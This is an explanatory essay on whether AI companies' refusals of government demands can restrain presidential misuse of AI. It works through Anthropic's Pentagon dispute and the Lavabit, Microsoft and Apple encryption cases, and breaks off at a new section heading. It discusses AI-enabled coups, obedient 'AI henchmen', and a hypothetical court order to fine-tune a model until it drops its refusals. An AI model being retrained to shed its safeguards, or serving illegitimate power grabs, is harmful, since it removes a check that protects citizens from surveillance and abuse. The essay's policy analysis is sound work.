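# Corporate refusal of government demands as a check on presidential misuse of AI

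## How a company's refusal could restrain a president

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Federal agencies mostly buy these companies' models instead of building comparable ones, so a president who wanted to use the best AI against citizens or political opponents would usually need a company's cooperation, which the company could refuse. The Constitution does not provide for this check, whose strength depends on contracts, engineering and market conditions as well as on law.

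### Why the government depends on private companies

Private firms build AI and sell it widely, whereas only the state held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out this difference after CIA Director John Ratcliffe likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons." According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

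The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025) plans to rely on commercial AI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described its policy as "commercial-first" when it announced awards to frontier AI companies in July 2025, including a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then, defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and defense contractors were building it into their own products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to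 start moving off the Anthropic tools that US forces were using in operations in Iran.

The government depends less on a company for a model it already has. A trained model consists of model weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic hands a Claude model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model as a software firm patches a program; it has to train a replacement. So a company that falls out with an administration can withhold its next model much more easily than one it has already delivered. Withholding the next model would matter a great deal for some purposes, because new models are much better than old ones, but last year's model might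 work well for sorting through intercepted messages.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using AI against the public or rivals to hold or extend power. Mass surveillance is the most readily available form. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of the government recording every conversation held in public, which he thinks would probably not violate the Constitution. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could go through them all. AI could transcribe them, connect them and produce a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties.

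A government might also target particular people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labor would remove that limit and make it easier to enforce the law selectively. For instance, an administration could search every opponent's tax filings and permits for violations while leaving its allies alone.

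Drones or robots could also do the work of soldiers and police, with no person able to refuse an order. Amodei's main fear about these machines is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

What counts as misuse is not always clear. Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda always illegitimate, but finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because democracies may need them for defense. Misuse can also be legal. If recording every public conversation is constitutional, a company that promises to support anything legal has promised to support that too.

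### The people who used to refuse

A supplier's refusal could matter to a president who commands the armed forces and a civilian workforce of millions, because rulers need other people's help. Davidson and colleagues write that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has checked power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general and then the deputy attorney general refused President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Soldiers have also often refused to take part in coups.

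*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why federal employees resist. The law protects employees who refuse illegal orders, and a later administration may prosecute those who obey them. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. Some talk to the press, which is how the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the surveillance programs Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013.

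Subordinates' exposure to prosecution became more important in 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* that presidents have broad immunity for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, imagined a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Commentators in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president was immune, so the people who receive the order would be the check on it.

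An AI system that replaces officials or soldiers has no career to protect and no fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues see every reason to expect that developers will optimize government AI for obedience unless the law requires something else. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which O'Keefe wrote with other co-authors, calls such systems "AI henchmen". A ruler could benefit from automating only part of the government. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces have been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

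As AI takes over government work, fewer people are in a position to refuse a president's demands. Those who remain include the people who make the AI, because they decide how to train it, who gets it and on what terms. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to put rules against assisting coups into their government contracts. They think such rules would be somewhat durable because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own.

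Anthropic has also tried to train its AI model, Claude, to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks it to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This refusal still depends on the company, which chose to train for it and could stop. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the document.

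The analogy between soldier and supplier is loose, and the differences mostly make the supplier look like a weaker check. A soldier hears the order and can judge it, while a supplier sells a general tool months in advance and may never learn what a customer did with it. The soldier also has a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, whereas the supplier's limits rest largely on a contract and its executives' courage. Because there are very few suppliers, each refusal counts for more, but an administration also has fewer companies to pressure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes the executive branch's "enormous leverage" over them. The suppliers also have interests of their own. Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and Amodei concedes that AI companies, including his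 own, are among the dangers.

Little of this replacement has happened so far. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the coup risk they describe requires AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and O'Keefe and colleagues found a year later that AI had yet to transform the executive branch. Many people who could refuse are still in place. But O'Keefe and colleagues also think that existing systems could already support several of the trends that worry them, including expanded surveillance and automated law enforcement. It seems right to address these threats before the risk of a coup, because AI can already do much of a surveillance analyst's reading, while suppressing a protest still takes people.

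### What a government can demand and how a company can respond

"Refusal" covers several different acts, because governments ask companies for different things.

| Demand | An example with an AI company |
|---|---|
| Hand over data | Investigators want a user's conversations with a chatbot |
| Build or alter something | An agency wants a model without its trained refusals |
| Accept terms of use | A department wants a contract that permits every lawful use |
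| Stop serving someone | An official wants the company to close a critic's account |

The government can demand data that a company already has, or it can demand that the company build or alter something, which forces its engineers to work for the government. Apple objected to this in 2016 when it refused to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone.

Demands about terms concern a company's usage policy, the rules in its terms that say what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026, the company refused to replace those limits with an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the usage policy forbids it. Accepting such a term has broader effects than granting a request for one user's data, because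 the company agrees in advance to many requests it has not seen.

When the government instead demands that a company stop serving someone, the company refuses by continuing to serve that person, who benefits from the refusal.

A company can respond in five ways. It can comply. It can litigate, which gains time and may create a public record but leaves the decision to a judge. It can decline a contract, if the government is asking as a customer rather than issuing an order. It can redesign its product so that it cannot comply, for example by encrypting messages with keys that only users hold. Or it can shut the service down, but this cuts off every other customer, and the government keeps any model weights it already has.

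If an AI company redesigns its systems so that it cannot read its customers' prompts, it cannot hand them over to investigators. But it also cannot notice when a government customer is using the model to draw up lists of dissidents.

### Five conditions for a refusal to work

A refusal prevents misuse only if five conditions hold at the same time. The later sections test these conditions against the law and what happened when companies refused.

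1. **The company knows what the government is asking.** A request for data or for new software usually tells the company something about its purpose. A customer's everyday use of a model need not. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and that although Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, records risk scores for prompts, Anthropic has no access to the scores.

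2. **The law lets the company decline.** Some demands are requests and some are orders, and officials can try to turn one into the other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense.

3. **The company can enforce its limit in practice.** A limit may exist on paper only. The same court described the usage policy for the Pentagon's work as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement on Anthropic's side. If an agency broke the policy in secret, the company would have a good claim for breach of contract and no idea that it had one.

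4. **The company survives the penalty.** An administration that cannot compel a company may still punish it, as the Pentagon did in March 2026 when it made Anthropic the subject of a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes its products from them. Survival here means more than avoiding bankruptcy. A company that gives in after six months of lost business has also failed the test.

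5. **Nobody else supplies the same thing.** The government's dependence on the industry does not amount to dependence on any one firm. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" without its concerns. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, named OpenAI, xAI and Google as the other frontier suppliers and expected minimal disruption from the change, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, is going further: in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), its chief AI officer described infrastructure for swapping between models from any vendor or country, open-source Chinese ones included. A government could also become its own supplier, and Davidson and colleagues point to calls, one of them from a congressional commission, for a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

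If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice, they are not independent. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model will also struggle to enforce limits on that use, and the government loses less by punishing a company with many rivals.

A refusal can accomplish something even if it doesn't stop the president. In 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both refused Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Nixon then turned to the next official in the Justice Department, Robert Bork, who carried out the order. But the refusals made the firing a public scandal, and within two weeks the administration had to appoint a new special prosecutor.

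## Orders to hand over data or encryption keys: Lavabit and Microsoft

When the government wants data that a company already holds, it usually gets a court order. If the company still refuses, the judge can hold it in civil contempt and impose a penalty, often a daily fine, that lasts until the company obeys. Criminal contempt instead punishes past disobedience. A company generally cannot appeal an order to produce evidence until a court has held it in contempt for disobeying.

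In 2013, the email service Lavabit and Microsoft each refused an order to hand over data or encryption keys, and federal courts held both in contempt. Judges had approved both orders as part of criminal investigations, so the cases are better evidence of how long a company can hold out against a court than of whether a judge would notice an abusive request.

### Lavabit, 2013

Lavabit was an email service with more than 400,000 users and one owner, Ladar Levison. Its selling point was encrypting paying customers' stored mail, which many providers did not do. Like most online services, it also encrypted messages traveling between users and its servers. Encryption in transit relied on pairs of keys. Anyone could lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could unlock it. Lavabit used five pairs for all its users, one for each mail protocol it supported. Judge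 G. Steven Agee explained in the Fourth Circuit's opinion, *In re: Under Seal* (2014), that giving up one private key could therefore expose every user.

On June 28, 2013, the government obtained a pen/trap order for one user, whose identity the court kept secret. Such an order lets investigators record an account's metadata as it is created, including who the user writes to, who writes back, when, and from which internet address. It does not cover the contents of messages and is easier to get than a warrant for them. The company must provide the technical help needed to install the recording device.

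FBI agents met Levison that day. He indicated that he could decrypt the user's information but would not, because he did not want to "defeat" his own system. The government immediately returned to the magistrate judge for a second order requiring unencrypted data. Levison then ignored the FBI's requests to talk, and on July 9 the district court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt.

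On July 13, Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or occasionally before then as his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government declined because it wanted the data in real time and couldn't have checked what he sent. On July 16 it obtained a warrant for the encryption keys themselves. Levison came to court the same day without a lawyer, agreed to let the FBI install its device and objected to giving up the keys. The device proved useless without them because nobody could pick the target's messages out of the encrypted traffic.

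What began as an order about one user now affected all of Lavabit's users. In a brief supporting Lavabit, the American Civil Liberties Union stressed that the FBI could not isolate the target's data without scanning everyone else's. The district judge, Claude Hilton, accepted that the government would not collect the other users' data, even though the keys would make that possible. On August 1 he ordered Lavabit to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day.

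Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI 11 printed pages of largely illegible characters in 4-point type, which he said were the keys. The government told him to provide them in a standard electronic format by the morning of August 5. He didn't, and that day the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he did. On August 7 he handed over the keys. He also shut Lavabit down, writing on its website that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people." The FBI had lost six weeks of the target's metadata, and Lavabit no longer carried any mail.

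Levison and Lavabit appealed the contempt finding. The main question was whether a pen/trap order can require a company to hand over an encryption key. The statute requires companies to provide "technical assistance necessary to accomplish the installation" of the device. Lavabit took this to mean help attaching the device, while the government argued in its brief that the keys were necessary to install and operate it. Lavabit's reading would entitle the FBI to install a device that recorded nothing it could use, while the government's would allow an order meant to cover one person's metadata to produce a key to the contents of every user's mail.

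The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without choosing between these readings. Appeals courts normally consider only arguments that a party has already made in the trial court, and Levison had never argued there that the statute did not authorize the order. His only objection there was one sentence about compromising the secure communications on his network, which Agee dismissed as a "vague statement of personal preference." At the August 1 hearing, Lavabit had even conceded that the government was entitled to the information. Appeals courts can make an exception for plain errors, but Lavabit did not argue that this error was plain. The company also challenged the warrant, partly on constitutional grounds, but the court declined to consider that challenge because the pen/trap order was enough by itself to support the contempt finding. Another company could still raise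 the question of keys if it did so in the trial court.

### Microsoft, 2013 to 2018

Microsoft's case concerned email it had already stored. On December 4, 2013, Magistrate Judge James Francis in New York issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause to believe it was being used for drug trafficking. He issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that governs when companies must give the government their customers' communications. Under this kind of warrant, the company collects the material and gives it to the government, so officers don't search the company's servers themselves.

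Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft stored accounts according to the country users selected at registration, which it did not verify. Its American staff could retrieve the emails from their offices, but Microsoft refused and asked the court to quash that part of the warrant. According to the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the company relied on the word "warrant", arguing that American warrants traditionally authorize searches only on American territory. The government answered that this kind of warrant works like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce whatever it controls, regardless of where it is stored.

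Francis sided with the government in April 2014, and Chief Judge Loretta Preska affirmed the ruling in July. Microsoft and the government then agreed to ask Preska to hold the company in contempt, to remove any doubt about the appeals court's jurisdiction. In their agreement, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Joint Appendix* (2017), Microsoft stated that it did not intend to comply fully while it sought further review. Preska held it in contempt in September 2014 without imposing a fine. The government kept the right to ask for penalties if its investigation changed materially, or if Microsoft lost the appeal and still refused to comply.

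Microsoft won the appeal in July 2016. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Second Circuit found no sign that Congress had meant these warrants to reach servers abroad. In January 2017 the court declined to rehear the case, over four written dissents. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear it, but Congress settled the matter before the Court ruled.

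Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending law, and it took effect on March 23, 2018. It requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then got a new warrant for the same information. On April 17, the U.S. Supreme Court declared *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) moot, vacated Microsoft's victory and told the lower courts to vacate the contempt finding as well. But the law firm Shearman & Sterling noted that the act also gave companies a way to challenge demands that conflict with foreign law.

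### Why Microsoft held out longer

| | Lavabit | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators wanted | One user's live metadata, then keys that could expose all users | One user's stored email |
| Delay | 40 days | More than four years |
| Cost of refusing | A $5,000 daily fine for about two days, and the business | Years of legal fees, but no fine |
| What ended the refusal | The fine | A new law |

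Money and lawyers explain part of the difference. Microsoft had more than a billion customers and used three outside law firms in the Second Circuit, where Apple, Amazon, Verizon and the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs on its side. Levison had no lawyer at the July 16 hearing, when he most needed one to tell him to challenge the statute. Agee remarked that the court probably should not have let a company appear without a lawyer.

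Publicity also helped Microsoft. Both cases began under seal, but Microsoft's became public in the spring of 2014, while it was still in the district court. Lavabit's outside supporters filed their briefs on appeal, after Levison had given up the keys and lost the chance to make his best arguments.

Resisting was also a way for Microsoft to keep customers. Rajesh Jha, a corporate vice president, told the court in June 2014 that foreign customers were delaying moves to Microsoft's cloud services, or choosing providers outside the United States, because they worried about American access to their data. Some had mentioned Francis's ruling. Levison, however, could not protect his business by resisting. Giving up the keys would have ruined what he was selling, and refusing meant a fine he could not escape in court because he had failed to make the necessary argument.

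The government's patience may have mattered as much as any of this. The email it wanted from Microsoft was already stored, so prosecutors could wait, and they agreed to a contempt finding without a fine because they wanted a quick appeal. With Lavabit, they lost metadata every day they waited, so they pressed for penalties within weeks. An administration in a hurry could treat a large company the same way, and a judge could set a fine large enough to matter to it. Four years is therefore close to the longest delay an AI company could hope for, and it should expect less.

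Microsoft's win was also easy to undo because it rested on the meaning of a statute, which Congress can amend. A constitutional ruling would have been much harder to reverse. Still, Microsoft forced the executive branch to ask Congress for a power it had claimed to have already. Having to ask Congress would seriously hinder a president whom Congress did not trust, but it would do little to stop one whose party would put the change into a spending bill.

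### Orders for chatbot conversations

The Stored Communications Act probably covers what people type into chatbots. Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argues this in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the "contents" of those communications. Prompts and a chatbot's replies seem to qualify as contents too, so the government should need a warrant to get them.

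If Pfefferkorn is right, the CLOUD Act applies as well, and an AI company could not keep its users' conversations from investigators by storing them in Dublin. Investigators would rarely need a key like Lavabit's, because they can ask for stored conversations that the company can read. They could presumably still use a pen/trap order to record when and from where a suspect logs in.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of several child-abuse sites, who described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. The government didn't know his name, so it asked OpenAI for the account that matched those prompts, along with its other conversations and payment details. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet of data, according to *Eight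 (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). In February 2026, Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reported a warrant for a harassment suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot. By August, the Washington Post had found at least 12 American cases in two years that involved chatbot histories, according to *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026).

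The companies' own counts are higher and growing quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for the content of conversations, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data, such as names and payment records, rose from 57 to 620. Anthropic gets far fewer. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two requests for content and 20 for other data. The company answered both content requests and seven of the others.

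OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received in the second half of 2025. The other 13 were not necessarily refusals, since a company may have no matching data or an agency may withdraw a request. These figures leave out national security demands, which companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the same six months was 0 to 249.

Both companies' policies allow them to resist some demands. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content, and Anthropic promises to challenge or reject overly broad or legally deficient requests. A harder test would be a "reverse prompt warrant", which would require a company to identify everyone who had typed a particular prompt. A government could use one to find people planning a protest. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters, and whether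 the ties of its chief executive, Sam Altman, to the Trump administration would affect its decision. The ChatGPT warrant of 2025 sought data from only one account, but it suggests that OpenAI can search its users' conversations for a particular prompt.

Google has already faced a version of this problem. Police used "geofence" warrants to ask it who had been near a certain place, and these came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location history so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should learn from this, but they would have to give up more, because investigators want the records of past conversations that make a chatbot more useful to its customers.

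## Orders to write new software: Apple and the FBI

Lavabit and Microsoft already had what investigators wanted, but in February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write new software that would weaken the security of one of its phones. Apple objected, and the case ended six weeks later without a ruling on whether a court can force a company to do this. An AI company could face a similar order, because some of the limits on its models are built in through training and removing them takes work.

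### What the court ordered

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, San Bernardino County, had issued to him. A judge approved a warrant to search it and the county consented, but nobody had the passcode.

A computer can find a short passcode by trying every combination; a four-digit code has only 10,000. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the iPhone's software could erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses. It also imposed delays between guesses and required someone to type each one by hand. The FBI could not install different software because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's electronic signature.

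On February 16, before Apple had a chance to respond, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered the company to help. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to help disable the auto-erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically and remove any delay the software added. Pym suggested that Apple write and sign a file coded to this phone's unique identifier, so it would not run on any other phone. Apple could keep the phone at its own facility while the FBI entered guesses remotely. It could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object.

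Apple estimated that six to ten engineers would have to spend much of their time for two to four weeks writing, documenting and testing the new code the FBI wanted, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016).

### The three factors

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders necessary or appropriate to carry out their other lawful orders, in this case the search warrant. Orders under the Act must also be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law."

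The leading precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI wanted to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials, and needed the phone company's help to do it without alerting the suspects. The Supreme Court held that a judge could compel that help. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether the government needed its help. The suspects were using the company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility that used pen registers itself. The work was slight, and the government would pay for it.

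Apple and the FBI disagreed about all three factors. *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016) argued that Apple stayed closely connected to its phones after selling them because it still owned the operating system, decided what software the phones could run, and had designed the barrier that was blocking the search. Apple (2016) replied that it did not own the phone, could not read the data on it, and had nothing to do with the crime, which had ended months earlier. It argued that the government's theory would keep a manufacturer connected to its products forever.

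Prosecutors argued that assigning ten engineers would be a small burden for Apple, which had more than 100,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $200 billion. They also cited *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld an order requiring a phone company to program its computers to trace calls. Apple answered that the "programming" had consisted of a technician using a teletypewriter, and that the phone company already traced calls for its own purposes.

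Apple worried less about the engineers' time than about how the software would be used later. FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that the bureau would "of course" return to court with similar requests, and Manhattan's district attorney had at least 155 devices he wanted to open. An Apple engineer said that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. Prosecutors replied that an altered version would not run unless Apple signed it again, and that if Apple could guard its signing key, it could guard this file too. Their reply addressed the risk of theft well, but it did much less to address the risk that other prosecutors would ask a judge to order a second signature.

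In its motion to vacate the order, Apple also asked what would stop the government from ordering it to write code that secretly turned on a phone's microphone (the motion's introduction appears in BrokeAndBroker.com's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*, 2016). The Justice Department pointed to the Fourth Amendment, the other two factors and judges' discretion, all of which depend on a judge recognizing the abuse.

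Prosecutors also responded to complaints about the work by writing in a footnote that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and signing key. They had not demanded these because they thought Apple would like that even less, but they offered it as an alternative if Apple preferred not to have its programmers do the work. They cited the ruling against Lavabit in support. Apple called this an implicit threat with "catastrophic" implications for security, since anyone with the code and key could make software that any iPhone would accept. The footnote showed a weakness in arguing that compliance is too much work, because the government can offer to take the company's tools and do the work itself.

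On the last factor, necessity, the Justice Department told the court on March 10 that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. Apple doubted that the government had looked hard enough and noted its refusal to say whether other agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could help. The FBI had also had the password to Farook's iCloud account changed soon after the attack, so the phone could no longer be made to back itself up to Apple's servers. Comey called the password change a mistake, though prosecutors maintained that a backup would have failed anyway.

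### The claim that code is speech

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject. Courts had recognized computer code as a form of speech, and writing it involves choices about language and structure. Apple had taken a public position on privacy when it designed its security features. The order would have required its engineers to write code that reflected the government's position instead, and to sign that code, which Apple considered an endorsement.

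Prosecutors answered that the order concerned the software's function rather than any message it expressed. They argued that Apple could write the code however it liked and that nobody outside the company would read it. They relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring universities that took federal money to give military recruiters equal access, even if their law schools objected to military policy. They also noted that courts routinely compel speech by making witnesses testify.

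Apple's claim that its signature would imply endorsement was weak, since the public would have known that Apple was signing under orders. Its objection to the government's theory was stronger. If an order to write something counts as regulating conduct whenever the result is useful, Apple argued, the state could make an artist paint a recruiting poster.

### The ruling in Brooklyn

While Pym was considering these arguments, Apple won a similar case in New York. The Drug Enforcement Administration wanted to open the iPhone of Jun Feng, a defendant in a methamphetamine case. The phone ran an older operating system that Apple could bypass without writing new software. Apple had helped in at least 70 earlier cases and had supplied wording for the order in this one. But Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to rule without hearing from the company, which then opposed the request. Orenstein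 denied the request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* on February 29, 2016, although it asked less of Apple than Pym's order did.

Orenstein relied mainly on the Act's requirement that orders be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." The government read the Act to let a court issue any order that helped carry out a warrant unless Congress had prohibited it. On that reading, he reasoned, a court could issue such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against a bill authorizing them, because rejecting the bill would not prohibit the orders. He concluded that courts cannot use the Act to give the executive branch a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant.

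Orenstein thought Congress had done that here. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires telephone carriers to make their networks ready for wiretaps but exempts "information services," a category he thought included Apple. Congress had since discussed broadening these duties but had not done so. On the day the government asked Orenstein for the order, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation.

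The Justice Department reasonably replied that Congress had never voted on such a bill. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against inferring much from proposals that Congress fails to pass, since members may think existing law already covers the matter. Orenstein's argument is most persuasive when Congress has clearly rejected something, and the record here was less clear than in the hypothetical vote he described.

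Orenstein would have ruled for Apple on the three factors anyway. Feng had used his own phone, and Apple was declining to help the search rather than obstructing it. Orenstein also refused to measure the burden only in hours and money. At the hearing, he had asked whether the Act could force a drug maker that objected to capital punishment to supply drugs for lethal injections. The government's lawyers had no ready answer, and later wrote that the answer would depend on the facts. On necessity, he noted that the government had told another court a few months earlier that it had technology to override iPhone passcodes. The government now said that this tool might erase Feng's data.

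A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The government asked a district judge to overturn Orenstein's ruling, but on April 22 it reported that someone had supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

### How the FBI got in without Apple

On March 21, the day before a scheduled hearing, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it reported that the method had worked. Pym ended the case on March 29 with her *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), which also denied both sides' motions as moot. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and revealed nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

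The Justice Department's inspector general later investigated whether the FBI had misled Congress and the court about needing Apple's help. He found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were not inaccurate when they made them. But the FBI had searched poorly for a way to open it. According to the inspector general's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the chief of one technical unit said that the unit trying to open the phone had never asked him for help. His unit was in touch with the vendor that eventually succeeded. Fortune (2018) reported that the method was ready by March 16, after his unit asked the vendor to prioritize the work. Prosecutors had told the court six days earlier that only Apple could help.

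Some officials also wanted to use the case in the FBI's wider fight over encryption. Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, said the bureau had seen this phone as "the poster child case" for that fight. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the FBI's cryptographic unit was frustrated when the vendor unlocked the phone and so ended the case against Apple. When the government tells a judge that a company's help is indispensable, the judge therefore has reason to ask who else the government has approached.

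Neither case reached an appeals court, which left open whether the All Writs Act can force a company to write new software, whether harm to other customers counts as a burden, and whether compelled code is compelled speech. Apple never had to build the tool or pay a fine like the one that made Lavabit give in, but the FBI got into the phone without its help.

### An order to retrain a model

Suppose the FBI suspects members of a protest movement of planning sabotage and has a warrant to search a server holding millions of their messages. Agents use an AI model to read the messages, but the model refuses to identify the people behind the anonymous accounts. The FBI asks a court to order the company that made the model to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples until it answers such requests.

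The All Writs Act could apply only because there is a warrant to carry out. If a president wanted the same model to track every critic of the administration, there would be no warrant for a court to help carry out, and the Act does not give judges a general power to make companies help the government. The danger is that a warrant in one real investigation would produce a tool that the government then wanted to use in other investigations.

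The company's connection to the case would depend on what the suspects had done. If they had used its model to plan the sabotage, the company would somewhat resemble the phone company whose lines carried the suspects' calls. If the FBI only wanted the model to help agents get through the messages faster, the company would be further from the case than Apple was, because Apple's software kept agents from the evidence, while these agents can already read the messages without the model.

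The work would probably be a light burden, because AI companies routinely fine-tune models and the government could pay for the engineers and computers. The company would do better to argue, as Apple did, that the software it was ordered to make is harmful and offensive to it. Published rules against helping with political surveillance would support that claim. The claim would be weaker if the company already sold the government a version of its model that refuses less, because New York Telephone's own use of pen registers counted against the phone company.

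The company could also point out that the retrained model could be used in other cases. Pym's order tied Apple's file to a single phone, but a model that identifies anonymous activists from their messages on this server could do the same with any other messages. A judge could reduce this risk by letting the company keep the model on its own servers and delete it afterward. The company would still have to check whether the retraining had weakened the model's other refusals, since fine-tuning can do this unintentionally.

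Prosecutors might again offer to do the work themselves, this time by asking for the model weights. This threat would be more credible than the one against Apple. An Apple engineer had suggested that the government would not know enough about Apple's software to modify it effectively, but fine-tuning requires much less knowledge of how a company built its model. Apple was reportedly trying to design phones that it could not open, but an AI company could not protect itself by designing a model that nobody can retrain, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

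The company's best defense would be that the FBI doesn't need its help. The agents could read the messages themselves, use a competitor's model, or fine-tune a model whose maker has published the weights. But if the company wins because the FBI has alternatives, the FBI can use them, and the activists lose their anonymity anyway. If one company's model were far better than all others, its refusal would do more to stop the surveillance, but a judge would also have more reason to order the company to help.

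An AI company would have a somewhat stronger free-speech argument than Apple had. Prosecutors could say that Apple's file was meant to do something rather than express anything, but a language model produces text, and engineers might have to write or select examples of answers they think it should not give. The government would reply that only investigators would see the results, and a court would have to decide whether a model's answers are the company's speech.

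Orenstein's reading of the Act might also help. CALEA's definition of an information service covers offering a capability for "generating," "transforming" or "processing" information via telecommunications, which describes a chatbot quite well. But another judge could agree with the Justice Department that CALEA is irrelevant.

A company would have a good chance of defeating this order, mainly because the government would struggle to prove that it needed this particular model. The company could at least make its case to a judge. A president who wanted the model for general use, rather than for one search, would have more reason to turn to the Defense Production Act, which does not require an underlying warrant.

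## Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act
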